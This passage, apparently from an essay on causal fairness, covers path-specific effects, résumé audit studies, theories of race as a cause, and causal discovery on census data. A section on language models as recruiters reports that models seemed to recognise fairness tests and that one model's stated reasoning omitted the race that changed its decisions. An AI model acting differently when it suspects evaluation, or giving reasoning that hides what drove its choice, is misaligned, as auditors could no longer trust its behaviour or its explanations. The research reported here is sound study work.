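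Two familiar criteria are roughly special cases. If no variable is resolving, the attribute is not allowed to influence the prediction at all, which is a causal version of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal version of classification parity.

Kilbertus and colleagues also let the designer label some variables as proxies, which should not influence the prediction. This differs from the accounts of proxies that Hellman compared, since here a proxy is any effect of the protected attribute that the designer chooses to treat as one. A predictor R has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged:

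P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Deleting the proxy may not achieve this. Suppose that employers avoid applicants with certain names, which costs those applicants two years of work experience on average. A hiring model that gives one point for each year of experience will pass on the effect of the name even if the name is not an input. To cancel the effect, the model has to use the name and add two points for those applicants. It would still penalise them for any experience they lost because of race in other ways.

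The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" suit different default assumptions. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with the "benevolent" view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. They can agree about every variable they have discussed and still disagree about the rest. For example, if nobody has considered whether an applicant's undergraduate subject is a fair criterion, the sceptic will object to its use and the other will accept it.

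Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot generally show whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can produce the same data, yet when a variable is resolving, the predictor may have unresolved discrimination under only one of them.

Labels for whole variables can also be too crude. A Black student's grades may reflect both how much he knows and how hostile his school was to Black students. A college might want to use the first influence and remove the second. Methods based on path-specific effects, the parts of an influence that travel along chosen arrows, are designed to do this. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) fit a model to the data as closely as possible while limiting the effect along forbidden paths. Chiappa (2019) instead corrects the features that those paths have altered. If the school's hostility lowered the student's grade average by 0.2, her method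 would add the 0.2 back and leave the rest of his record alone. Both methods are more permissive than counterfactual fairness, but they also require causal knowledge that a college may not have.

### Splitting a disparity into three parts

An auditor who suspects discrimination may want to know how much of a gap each causal path produces. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides disparities into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The table applies these terms to a lender that approves fewer Black applicants than white ones.

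| Part | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What would change if race were different but every mediator stayed the same | Loan officers mark down Black applicants with equally good finances |
| Indirect | What would change if race stayed the same but the mediators took the values they would have had with a different race | Job discrimination lowers incomes, and the lender uses income |
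| Spurious | The part of the gap that race does not cause | Black residents of a town happen to be younger on average, and the lender prefers older borrowers |

Write Y(x, W(x′)) for the outcome a person would have with race x and the mediators they would have had with race x′. In the version used by Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, the parts for a change from race 0 to race 1 are:

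direct = P(Y(1, W(1 → 0))) − P(Y(0, W(0)))

indirect = P(Y(0, W(1))) − P(Y(0, W(0)))

spurious = observed gap − total effect of race

In the first formula, W(1 → 0) stands for mediators that keep their race 0 values, W(0), although race itself has changed to 1.

To show why the spurious part matters, Zhang and Bareinboim invent a firm that hires only educated applicants. In their example, education makes people less religious, so the firm hires fewer believers, although religion does not influence its decisions. Tests for direct and indirect effects detect nothing because the entire gap is spurious.

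Berarducci and colleagues applied the method to sex and income in American census records. They first treated education as a background variable and working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to earn $50,000 or less, and about 16 of those points were direct. They then used household relationship and native country as background variables, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was 17.4 points, of which 97% was spurious and almost none direct. They interpreted the second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

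The second result is hard to believe. The relationship variable has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so it partly records sex. Treating marriage as merely correlated with sex is also odd, because being a wife may affect a woman's pay quite differently from how being a husband affects a man's. If the analysts had drawn an arrow from sex to relationship, much of the spurious part would have become indirect.

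An analyst studying race would face similar choices. Parents' income might count as a background variable that correlates with race, or as a result of how employers treated the parents because of their race. With the same data, this choice can determine whether an effect is classified as indirect or spurious.

### Who decides which paths are permitted?

Plečko and Bareinboim use the law to decide which causal paths are permitted. In their procedure, a direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment. An indirect or spurious effect is evidence of disparate impact unless it runs through variables justified by business necessity. The analyst must list these variables in advance.

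The list can't capture everything a court would consider, such as whether an equally good test would exclude fewer people. It also has to come from somewhere. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company required a high school diploma for its better jobs:

race → diploma → job

The path from race through diploma to hiring has the same structure as the path from sex through department to admission. Bickel treated the role of department as a reason to clear Berkeley, whereas the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power because the company had not shown that a diploma was related to doing the jobs well. The two judgments differ because of facts about the jobs, which the arrows in a causal diagram do not represent.

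Some people who think statistically see no need for a list of allowable variables. They argue that an accurate classifier will give race no weight if it adds no predictive information beyond an applicant's income, debts and payment history. If race does improve the forecast, they say, a lender that ignores it is choosing to be less accurate.

The first claim is correct when the lender has recorded every relevant fact, but lenders rarely have. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income, 5% of those with savings will default and 15% of those without. If 60% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants have savings, 9% of the white applicants and 12% of the Black applicants will default. Knowing an applicant's race doesn't improve the forecast if the lender already knows whether the applicant has savings. A lender that lacks this information can make its forecasts more accurate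 on average by using race, but it will then assign a 12% risk to a Black applicant with savings whose real risk is 5%. That applicant would do better if the lender asked about savings.

Even if the lender recorded savings, it would still have to decide whether it may use them, given that past discrimination may explain why fewer Black applicants have them. The accurate classifier addresses the direct effect of race but not the indirect one. And if the list of allowable variables is long, a flexible model may infer race from a combination of them, so allowing each variable separately may amount to allowing the use of race.

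The philosopher Lily Hu thinks causal methods cannot settle this decision. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school, and asks what his white counterpart would look like. The counterpart might have a 3.7 at the same school, or a 3.9 when adjusted for the racial gap there. He might instead attend a mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, adjusted for the national gap. All of these gaps are real, so causal facts alone don't determine which comparison is fair to Jamal.

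Hu's deeper objection is that calling a path fair assumes the moral answer that the method was supposed to provide. We learn nothing new if the method produces decisions we already think are fair, and if it doesn't, we will change which paths we call fair until it does. Hu would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure should produce.

Defenders of the method can accept that the labels are moral judgements. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes a version of the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues, calls them "deliberate judgment calls". Their defence is that drawing the graph forces people to state these judgements where others can challenge them, and Hu grants that the exercise might help public debate. For example, two people who disagree about Berkeley can find that they agree about how departments treated applicants but disagree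 about whether the university should be held responsible for women's choice of department.

People also do not always adjust the labels to fit a verdict they have already reached. Someone might accept department as a resolving variable, learn that it accounts for the whole gap between men and women, and start asking why the departments that women chose had so few places. People can use their judgements about paths to correct their judgements about outcomes, and vice versa, as they do in most moral reasoning.

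The graph helps less with assumptions that nobody thought to include. The departments that attracted women had less money and fewer places, and a university has some control over how it divides its budget. If Berkeley had underfunded those departments because women applied to them, that would have been discrimination by almost anyone's standard. This discrimination would not appear as an arrow in the graph, because the variables describe individual applicants and the division of the budget was the same for all of them.

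## Identical résumés with different names: what it means to change race

William Kruskal thought that an experiment with fake applications might settle what Berkeley's admissions records could not. In the best-known experiment of this kind, on race and hiring, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one had a distinctively Black name, such as Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

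The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, although they mostly are. They assigned the names to résumés at random, so qualifications could not explain a difference in callbacks (invitations to interview).

| Share of résumés that led to a callback | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé | All |
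|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8.5% | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Black names | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.5% |

Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks overall than those with Black names, an advantage equal to about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 27% for white names but by only 8% for Black names, and the 8% increase could easily be due to chance. Companies that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated résumés with Black names no better than other companies did.

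### Names and social class

Names can also suggest an applicant's social class. Among Massachusetts girls given one of the experiment's white names, 92% had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 61% of those given one of its Black names. The gap among all girls born in the state was much smaller, 84% for white girls and 70% for Black girls, so the experiment may have exaggerated the class difference between white and Black applicants.

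If employers were reacting to class, names associated with less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a weak pattern in the opposite direction. Aisha, a name whose bearers tended to have better-educated mothers, got callbacks 2.2% of the time, while Latonya got them 9.1% of the time. But each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés, and each man's on about 70. The comparison also would not detect a recruiter who assumes that everyone with a distinctively Black name grew up poor, because that recruiter would treat Aisha and Latonya alike.

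The applicants' addresses, which the researchers also assigned at random, provide better evidence. Applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods got more callbacks. If recruiters had been inferring poverty from Black names, a good address should have helped applicants with those names more than applicants with white names, but it did not. This counts against the class explanation without ruling it out. It is also unclear whether assuming that a Black applicant is poor would be an alternative to racial discrimination or an example of it.

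### Language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models as the recruiters. They followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap in favour of white names than the one in Boston and Chicago. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate.

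GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The change appears in models from more than one company, which suggests developers have trained their models to avoid the bias against Black names and have sometimes overcorrected.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. The researchers tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's race outright instead of suggesting it with a name. Models that had been through the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, selected Black candidates about 8% more often than equally qualified white ones. In the ten cases where the researchers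 could compare a model before and after those stages, the training made the advantage about five times as large. Human employers in earlier experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. The trained models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

Other tests have found different patterns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models writing hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names.

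The results for newer models are closer to neutral. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. When the models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher, a gap small enough to be chance. Being first on a list of candidates mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

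The models may also have detected the test. When they ranked four identical applications with different names, they tied them every time. When asked later what such a request was for, they described a test of fairness 89% of the time. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, because the models seldom identified those rankings as a test unless the question suggested it.

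Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that explicit instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but that realistic details could bring back a gap in interview rates. The gap rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by six to nine points when given details about Meta. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

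Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap in that setting, but the gap returned when the employer became more selective. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of those cases. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without such details, so their results do not show that the newer models would remain neutral in a real company's hiring system.

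### Dialect, colleges and hobbies

Removing the names from applications may not close these gaps. A language model learns from text in which names, places, institutions and ways of speaking appear alongside information about race, so it can respond to an applicant's race even when neither the application nor the instructions mention it.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this on 620 invented Australian résumés without names. They varied only a section about community activities and interests, and asked nine models to guess the applicant's ethnic background. The models were right about 76% of the time, ranging from 100% with obvious clues to between 9% and 69% with the faintest ones. But when the models scored applicants for a job, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model can therefore have enough information to discriminate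 by race without doing so.

Colleges had a larger effect in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Open models given details about Meta favoured the applicants from the Black colleges.

Dialect has produced the opposite result. In *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared what language models associated with African Americans when a text named the group and when it was only written in African American English. The dialect has its own consistent grammar, in which "she be working late" means she often works late. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive descriptions when race was explicit but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. Training with human feedback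 seems to have improved what the models wrote about Black people without removing the prejudice against how some of them speak.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Every model was more likely to call a person hireable when their biography had a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of three percentage points. Every model was less likely to call a person hireable when their self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English, by an average of 31 points.

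A need for formal English could justify part of the gap in some jobs, though many people who speak African American English with friends write standard English at work. That need would not explain why 16 of the 19 models were also less likely to call the speaker intelligent, since each pair of texts had the same content.

The dialect penalty may not be about race alone. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives in questions about housing. The models did not show the same consistent penalty for Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, although its speakers share the race and nationality of those who speak the vernacular. As with the names in Boston and Chicago, it is hard to separate a reaction to race from a reaction to class.

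### Changing a belief about race

These experiments change the name on a résumé, but people usually describe the results by saying that an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white, which is a claim about a person. It isn't obvious what we should imagine when we consider that claim, since a white man with different parents, ancestry and childhood would hardly be the same applicant.

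Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe a long dispute about whether race can be a cause. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland limited causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". A drug qualifies because a researcher can give it to one patient and not another, but nobody can assign a race to an adult. Other theorists, including Judea Pearl, reply that whether one thing causes another does not depend on what researchers can do.

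In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed an answer that satisfies Holland's rule. They defined the treatment as the employer's perception of the applicant's race, which a researcher can change by changing the name on a résumé. The applicant's schooling and work history come before this perception, so the researcher can hold them fixed. This definition fits the legal idea of disparate treatment, but it covers only the effect of race at the moment of decision. If segregation sent an applicant to a worse school, an employer who ignores names may still reject her because of that school, and an experiment that lists the same school on both résumés will not detect this effect.

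Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a set of separable elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change one element at a time. On this account, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed names, Törnberg changed dialect as well, and neither needed to change anyone's race. This would explain their different results, but it assumes that changing one element leaves the others the same.

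### Race as a social position

Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They start from the view that race is socially constructed, meaning that social arrangements help make it what it is. In a thin version of this view, people are sorted into races by appearance and ancestry, and societies give this sorting its importance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection relies on a thicker version, in which social conditions are part of race itself, so that being Black in the United States partly means occupying a position that unequal schools, policing and housing have created.

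If so, a researcher can't hold these conditions fixed while changing only race. The same features also have different meanings for people of different races. A degree from Howard, for example, means something different for a white graduate than for a Black one.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the argument about sex and extend it to race. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that someone could in principle change one mechanism without disturbing the others. The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait, like shoe size, that influenced what people studied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many supposed effects of sex, such as expectations about which subjects suit women, are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. These social meanings also explain why sex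 discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An employer who refused to hire people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no comparable social meaning.

A researcher might send a man and a woman to interviews with the same résumé and the same answers, and have both wear skirts so that only their sex differs. The experiment would then compare an ordinary female applicant with a very unusual male one. If they instead wore what men and women usually wear to interviews, the comparison would be more natural, but the applicants would differ in clothing as well as sex.

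American courts face the same choice. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. It described a test in which a court changes "one thing at a time" and checks whether the result changes. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The instruction to change one thing doesn't determine which comparison is right.

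The same difficulty applies to perceived race. Suppose a prosecutor reads in an arrest file that the suspect is Black and therefore assumes he is poor. A researcher who adjusts for poverty may be removing part of the prosecutor's perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept experiments on discrimination, but they object when researchers present such an adjustment as a neutral way to isolate race, because it depends on a theory of what race is and a moral view of who deserves equal treatment. The question about Latonya's social class has the same problem, because it treats class and race as rival explanations.

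The thick view can seem to count too much as part of race. Two Black women may have gone to very different schools, and neither would become white by moving house. Defenders of the view can answer that a feature may be part of race without being enough to determine it. This is plausible, but it leaves unclear how much someone's schooling or housing must change before their race does, and researchers who claim to change race in an experiment need some answer.

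### Causes and correlates of race

The argument against race-correlated data depends on race being distinct from its correlates. The second premise is that race does not itself cause people to default, where "itself" means apart from their circumstances. If those circumstances are part of race, there may be nothing apart from them for the premise to describe. The graph race → employment → default would then have an arrow from a whole to one of its parts. Because race and its mediators could not vary separately, analysts could not calculate direct and indirect effects or choose which causal paths to permit.

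If segregated housing is part of what race is, a lender that uses ZIP codes is acting on race to some extent, however strongly or weakly the two are correlated. In the accounts of proxies that Hellman compared, by contrast, a ZIP code is something outside race that may or may not stand in for it.

The distinction between causes and correlates of the target still holds. Income remains a cause of repayment, and a ZIP code is usually only a correlate. A lender could therefore follow a rule that allows only causal features, but it could not assume that those features were separate from race, because income would be both a cause of repayment and part of the social position that makes up race.

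Hu and Kohler-Hausmann treat discrimination as a moral question. On their view, acting on part of race is wrong only if it treats people unjustly given what race is, so a lender that uses income isn't necessarily guilty of racial discrimination. Their view explains why people object to the use of income as well as ZIP codes. But it gives a bank much less guidance than a rule about causal features, since the bank must first know what justice requires of lenders.

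### Signals of race

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defended résumé experiments in 2022 by distinguishing race from its signals. Jamal's name lets an employer guess his race but doesn't make him Black. A researcher can therefore change the name without changing the race, and the employer will react as if the race had changed. The experiment reveals the effect of race along one causal path, from race to signal to decision.

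This account is natural for names but less convincing for everything else on the thick constructivist's list. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that Weinberger would also have to treat schooling, wealth and subordination as signals of race rather than parts of it. That would leave only appearance and ancestry as race, which is the thin view that the objection rejects.

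A name may also change how an employer reads the rest of a résumé. Perhaps a college looks less impressive, or a gap between jobs more worrying, under the name Jamal. This could explain why better credentials did so little for résumés with Black names in Boston and Chicago. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest a simpler explanation, that busy recruiters may have stopped reading when they saw a Black name. The name caused the rejection in either case, but it works as an isolated signal only if recruiters stopped reading.

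### Race at two levels

Mossé and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that names and schooling are parts of race, but they still hold that race can be a cause. They reconcile these claims by describing race and its parts in separate models.

They illustrate the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behaviour includes shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler model has only red and blue. An alignment is a rule that translates between the models. Here it assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, so a graph that included both colour and shade would violate modularity, although each model satisfies it on its own.

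The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both give the same results for interventions, a condition called causal consistency. Repainting a crimson object cyan and then translating the result into the simpler model's terms must give the same answer as changing red to blue in that model. If the bird pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, "red" would have no single effect on pecking, and the condition would fail.

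For a job application, the detailed model contains the applicant's attributes, such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. One alignment groups combinations of attributes into races, following whatever theory of race the researcher accepts. Another keeps only what appears on a résumé. Many different people could have the same résumé, and changing "Greg" to "Jamal" replaces a set of possible applicants who are mostly white with a set who are mostly Black. If both alignments are causally consistent, then:

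P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

The left side is the effect of race, and the right side is what the experiment measures. The name can be part of race without undermining the comparison, because no model includes both.

This answers the objection about modularity, but the equation holds only if different ways of changing race have similar effects. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency and treat it as largely an empirical question. Törnberg's results suggest that the condition fails for language models. Switching to a Black name raised hireability by three points and switching to African American English lowered it by 31, so there is no single effect of race to measure. The two experiments used different texts, and dialect may suggest education as well as race, but these differences are unlikely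 to explain the opposite signs. A researcher could restore consistency by using finer categories, such as Black applicants who write standard English and Black applicants who write African American English, but would then be measuring several effects instead of one.

Karvonen and Marks found a pattern of activity in open models that distinguished Black from white names, and set it to a neutral midpoint. This also greatly reduced the models' preference for applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The intervention, which nobody could perform on a human recruiter, provides some evidence that those models represent names and colleges as signs of the same thing.

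Even with a causally consistent abstraction, researchers still have to make a moral choice about whom to compare. A résumé typical of men named Greg may be rare among men named Jamal. A researcher might use it anyway, reasoning that a Black graduate of a mostly white school should have the same opportunities as his white classmates. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from causal consistency.

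Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "because of her race". Suppose a girl, Oona, isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. She could watch it if she were an adult, or if her society had different rules for children. Similarly, a Black applicant might have got an interview if she had been white, or if being Black had a different social meaning. A résumé experiment tests the claim about being white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are more interested in social meaning, and testing that would require a different society.

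### What a résumé experiment can show

Each account supports a different conclusion from the callbacks in Boston and Chicago.

| Account | What the experiment shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived race | Employers treated applicants worse because they believed them to be Black | What else employers assumed when they formed that belief |
| Bundle of sticks | One element of race, the name, reduced callbacks | The effects of the other elements |
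| Signals | Race affects callbacks through names | The effects of race on schooling and experience |
| Thick constructivism | Employers treated applicants with the same credentials differently, which was unjust if those credentials entitled them to the same treatment | How employers should treat people whose credentials differ because of racial inequality |
| Causal abstraction | Race reduced callbacks, if other ways of changing race would have had similar effects | Whether they would have |

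Whichever theory people hold of what it means to change race, they can condemn employers for responding differently to identical résumés with different names. Someone who doubts that race is a separable cause can still think that Lakisha Washington deserved the same response as Emily Walsh with the same résumé. The choice of theory matters more when an experiment finds no gap in responses, because a researcher who infers that a recruiter does not discriminate has to assume that no other relevant comparison would reveal a gap.

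This assumption is risky for hiring software. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class claims from Black applicants, women and older workers. Vendors in its position have an obvious reason to test their products by changing the names on résumés. All 19 of Törnberg's models would pass such a test for bias against Black names, but they would all put an applicant at a disadvantage if he introduced himself in African American English.

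## Census income data: learning causes from observations

Researchers can change the name on a résumé they invented, but a lender has only the records of real borrowers, whose incomes and addresses no experimenter assigned. The last step of the argument against race-correlated data is that the lender should use causal features. To do that, the lender must work out which features are causes, which it can rarely do from its records alone.

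Suppose the lender has records of 2,000 borrowers, half of them wealthy.

| | North of town | South of town |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy borrowers (5% default) | 800 | 200 |
| Other borrowers (20% default) | 200 | 800 |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 17% |

Among equally wealthy borrowers, address makes no difference to default. Two causal graphs would explain this:

address → wealth → default

address ← wealth → default

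In the first graph, living in the north helps people to become wealthy, perhaps because it has better jobs. In the second, wealthy people can afford to live there. Both graphs imply that address and default are independent given wealth, and both fit every number in the table. But they predict different results if everyone moved north. Under the first graph, 80% of borrowers would become wealthy and the overall default rate would fall from 12.5% to 8%. Under the second, nobody's wealth would change, and neither would the default rate. Address is therefore a causal feature only in the first graph and a correlate in the second, and more records of the same kind would not show which graph is right.

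Statisticians call such graphs equivalent. A third graph, default → wealth → address, belongs to the same set. The collider address → wealth ← default does not, because it implies the reverse of the pattern in the table. An algorithm can learn the direction of an arrow mainly from colliders. The search is also very large, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* notes that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs.

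### Breaking the tie

Time order rules out the third graph, since borrowers give their address before they default. It helps less with the other two. Someone's wealth in 2015 may influence where they live in 2020, which may influence their wealth in 2025, and a lender usually has data from only one of these dates.

An experiment would be more decisive than observational data. In the 1990s the American government held a lottery for housing vouchers that let poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. If the winners of such a lottery become wealthier than the losers, address influences wealth. But these experiments take years and include only people who apply, and few lenders could run one.

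Assumptions about the form of an influence can also help identify its direction. If X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus a coin toss counted as zero or one, then Y has two equally likely values for any X. In the other direction, a Y of 1 or 7 determines X exactly, while any other Y leaves two possibilities. If we assume that an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise unrelated to the cause, only X → Y fits. The method fails when influences are linear and the noise is bell-shaped, because both directions then fit equally well.

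Often the best source is someone who knows the institution. If landlords in the north demand proof of savings, wealth influences address. The lender could not have learned this from the table, though address may also influence wealth.

### Three algorithms and one dataset

Causal discovery uses algorithms to try to infer a causal graph from data. Much of the research on fairness uses the UCI Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people in American census records from 1994. The usual task is to use facts such as education, occupation, working hours, marital status, race and sex to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000.

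Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran three standard algorithms on these data in *Causal Humility* (2026). The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent, either on their own or with other variables held fixed. It then looks for colliders among the remaining lines and adds their arrows, followed by any others needed to avoid a loop or a new collider.

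Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) instead starts with a graph that has no lines and keeps adding the line that most improves a score. The score is higher for graphs that fit the data better and lower for graphs that are more complex. When no addition improves the score, GES removes lines for as long as that improves it.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) begins much like PC but allows for unrecorded common causes. Many of the correlations that PC would represent with an arrow could instead come from a hidden common cause, so FCI often leaves the ends of a line undetermined.

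The three algorithms gave different results. PC found a direct link from sex to income and several indirect ones, through marital status, household relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES produced a much sparser graph, with a direct link from sex to income but no directed path from race to income. Of the four traits the researchers examined (race, sex, age and marital status), only marital status had a fully directed path to income in FCI's graph. Even that path is open to doubt, since people who earn more may be more likely to marry.

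### When an algorithm finds no path

The GES graph shows only that this algorithm found no directed path from race to income in these data. Race may still influence income. The algorithm may have missed an influence too weak to justify the penalty for adding another line. With FCI, a single undetermined arrow stops a path from counting as fully directed. Influences can also cancel out, as they nearly did in Berkeley's departments, and all three algorithms assume that they never cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness.

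A graph also contains only the variables that somebody recorded. The Adult dataset lists people's years of schooling but not how good their schools were or who could get into them. An algorithm may therefore attribute an income difference to education when it began with unequal access to education.

The absence of a causal path from race to a score can be misleading. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) applied FCI to COMPAS records from Broward County and used background knowledge to determine some of the arrows. The resulting graph has no directed path from race to the risk score, so the score counts as counterfactually fair. Yet Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above five. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole gap, which they estimate at 23 to 28 points, to unmeasured common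 causes of race and the score.

They think this should still count as unfair, and suggest a defendant's ZIP code as a possible hidden variable. But an adult's ZIP code can't have caused their race and is much more likely to be an effect of it, in which case there is a causal path after all. The estimate's range is narrow because the graph allowed only one explanation for the gap, so the narrowness isn't reassuring either. For age, the graph allowed several explanations, and the direct effect of being over 30 could be anything from a 24-point fall in the chance of a high score to almost no change.

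### Hidden common causes

An analyst who can't measure a hidden cause can still work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the 1950s the statistician Jerome Cornfield used this approach to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. If a hidden gene fully explained why smokers have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which few people would find plausible.

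Modern sensitivity analysis follows the same steps. The analyst assumes that a hidden cause has a certain strength, recalculates the result, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion no longer holds. Experts then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible, because this can't be determined from the data.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied the idea to a predictor of law school grades that uses only the parts of students' college grades and LSAT scores that race does not explain. The simplest model assumes these remainders are unrelated, but something like expensive tutoring might raise both. The researchers let the remainders correlate up to a chosen limit and calculated how unfair the predictor would be at that limit. Unfairness generally rose with the limit but stayed below that of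 two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. An analysis of survey data from staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar result.

This is mildly encouraging for counterfactual fairness, but the comparison was uneven. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by their distance from the fair predictor, rather than testing them against the same hidden cause.

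### People missing from the records

The Adult dataset excludes anyone recorded as working no hours, which is partly why 67% of the people in it are men, compared with 49% of the American population at the time.

Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 men and half of its 1,000 women have degrees. All the men work, as do 70% of the women with degrees and 30% of the women without. A dataset of the town's workers will contain 1,000 men and 500 women, so two-thirds will be men, as in Adult. Half of the men in the dataset will have degrees, compared with 70% of the women. Sex and education are unrelated in the town, but a discovery algorithm would join them with a line because having a job is a collider and the dataset holds it fixed.

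Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that no causal graph can fix this within the usual kind of model. Most models of counterfactual fairness assume that people's background factors are unrelated to their sex. For that to be true of the people in Adult, changing a woman's sex would have to multiply her chance of being in the data by the same factor whatever her other features, and the sex ratio implies a factor of about 2.1. This is impossible, because a woman in the census records who had a job and met the other conditions was certain to be included, and her probability of inclusion can't rise from 1 to 2.1. Such models therefore give wrong answers about what the people in Adult would have been like if their sex had been different.

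Fawkes and colleagues left race out of this analysis because they thought the problem was more serious for race than for sex. A baby's sex is close to random, so in the whole population it resembles a randomly assigned treatment in an experiment. But race correlates from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

### Features recorded less accurately for some groups

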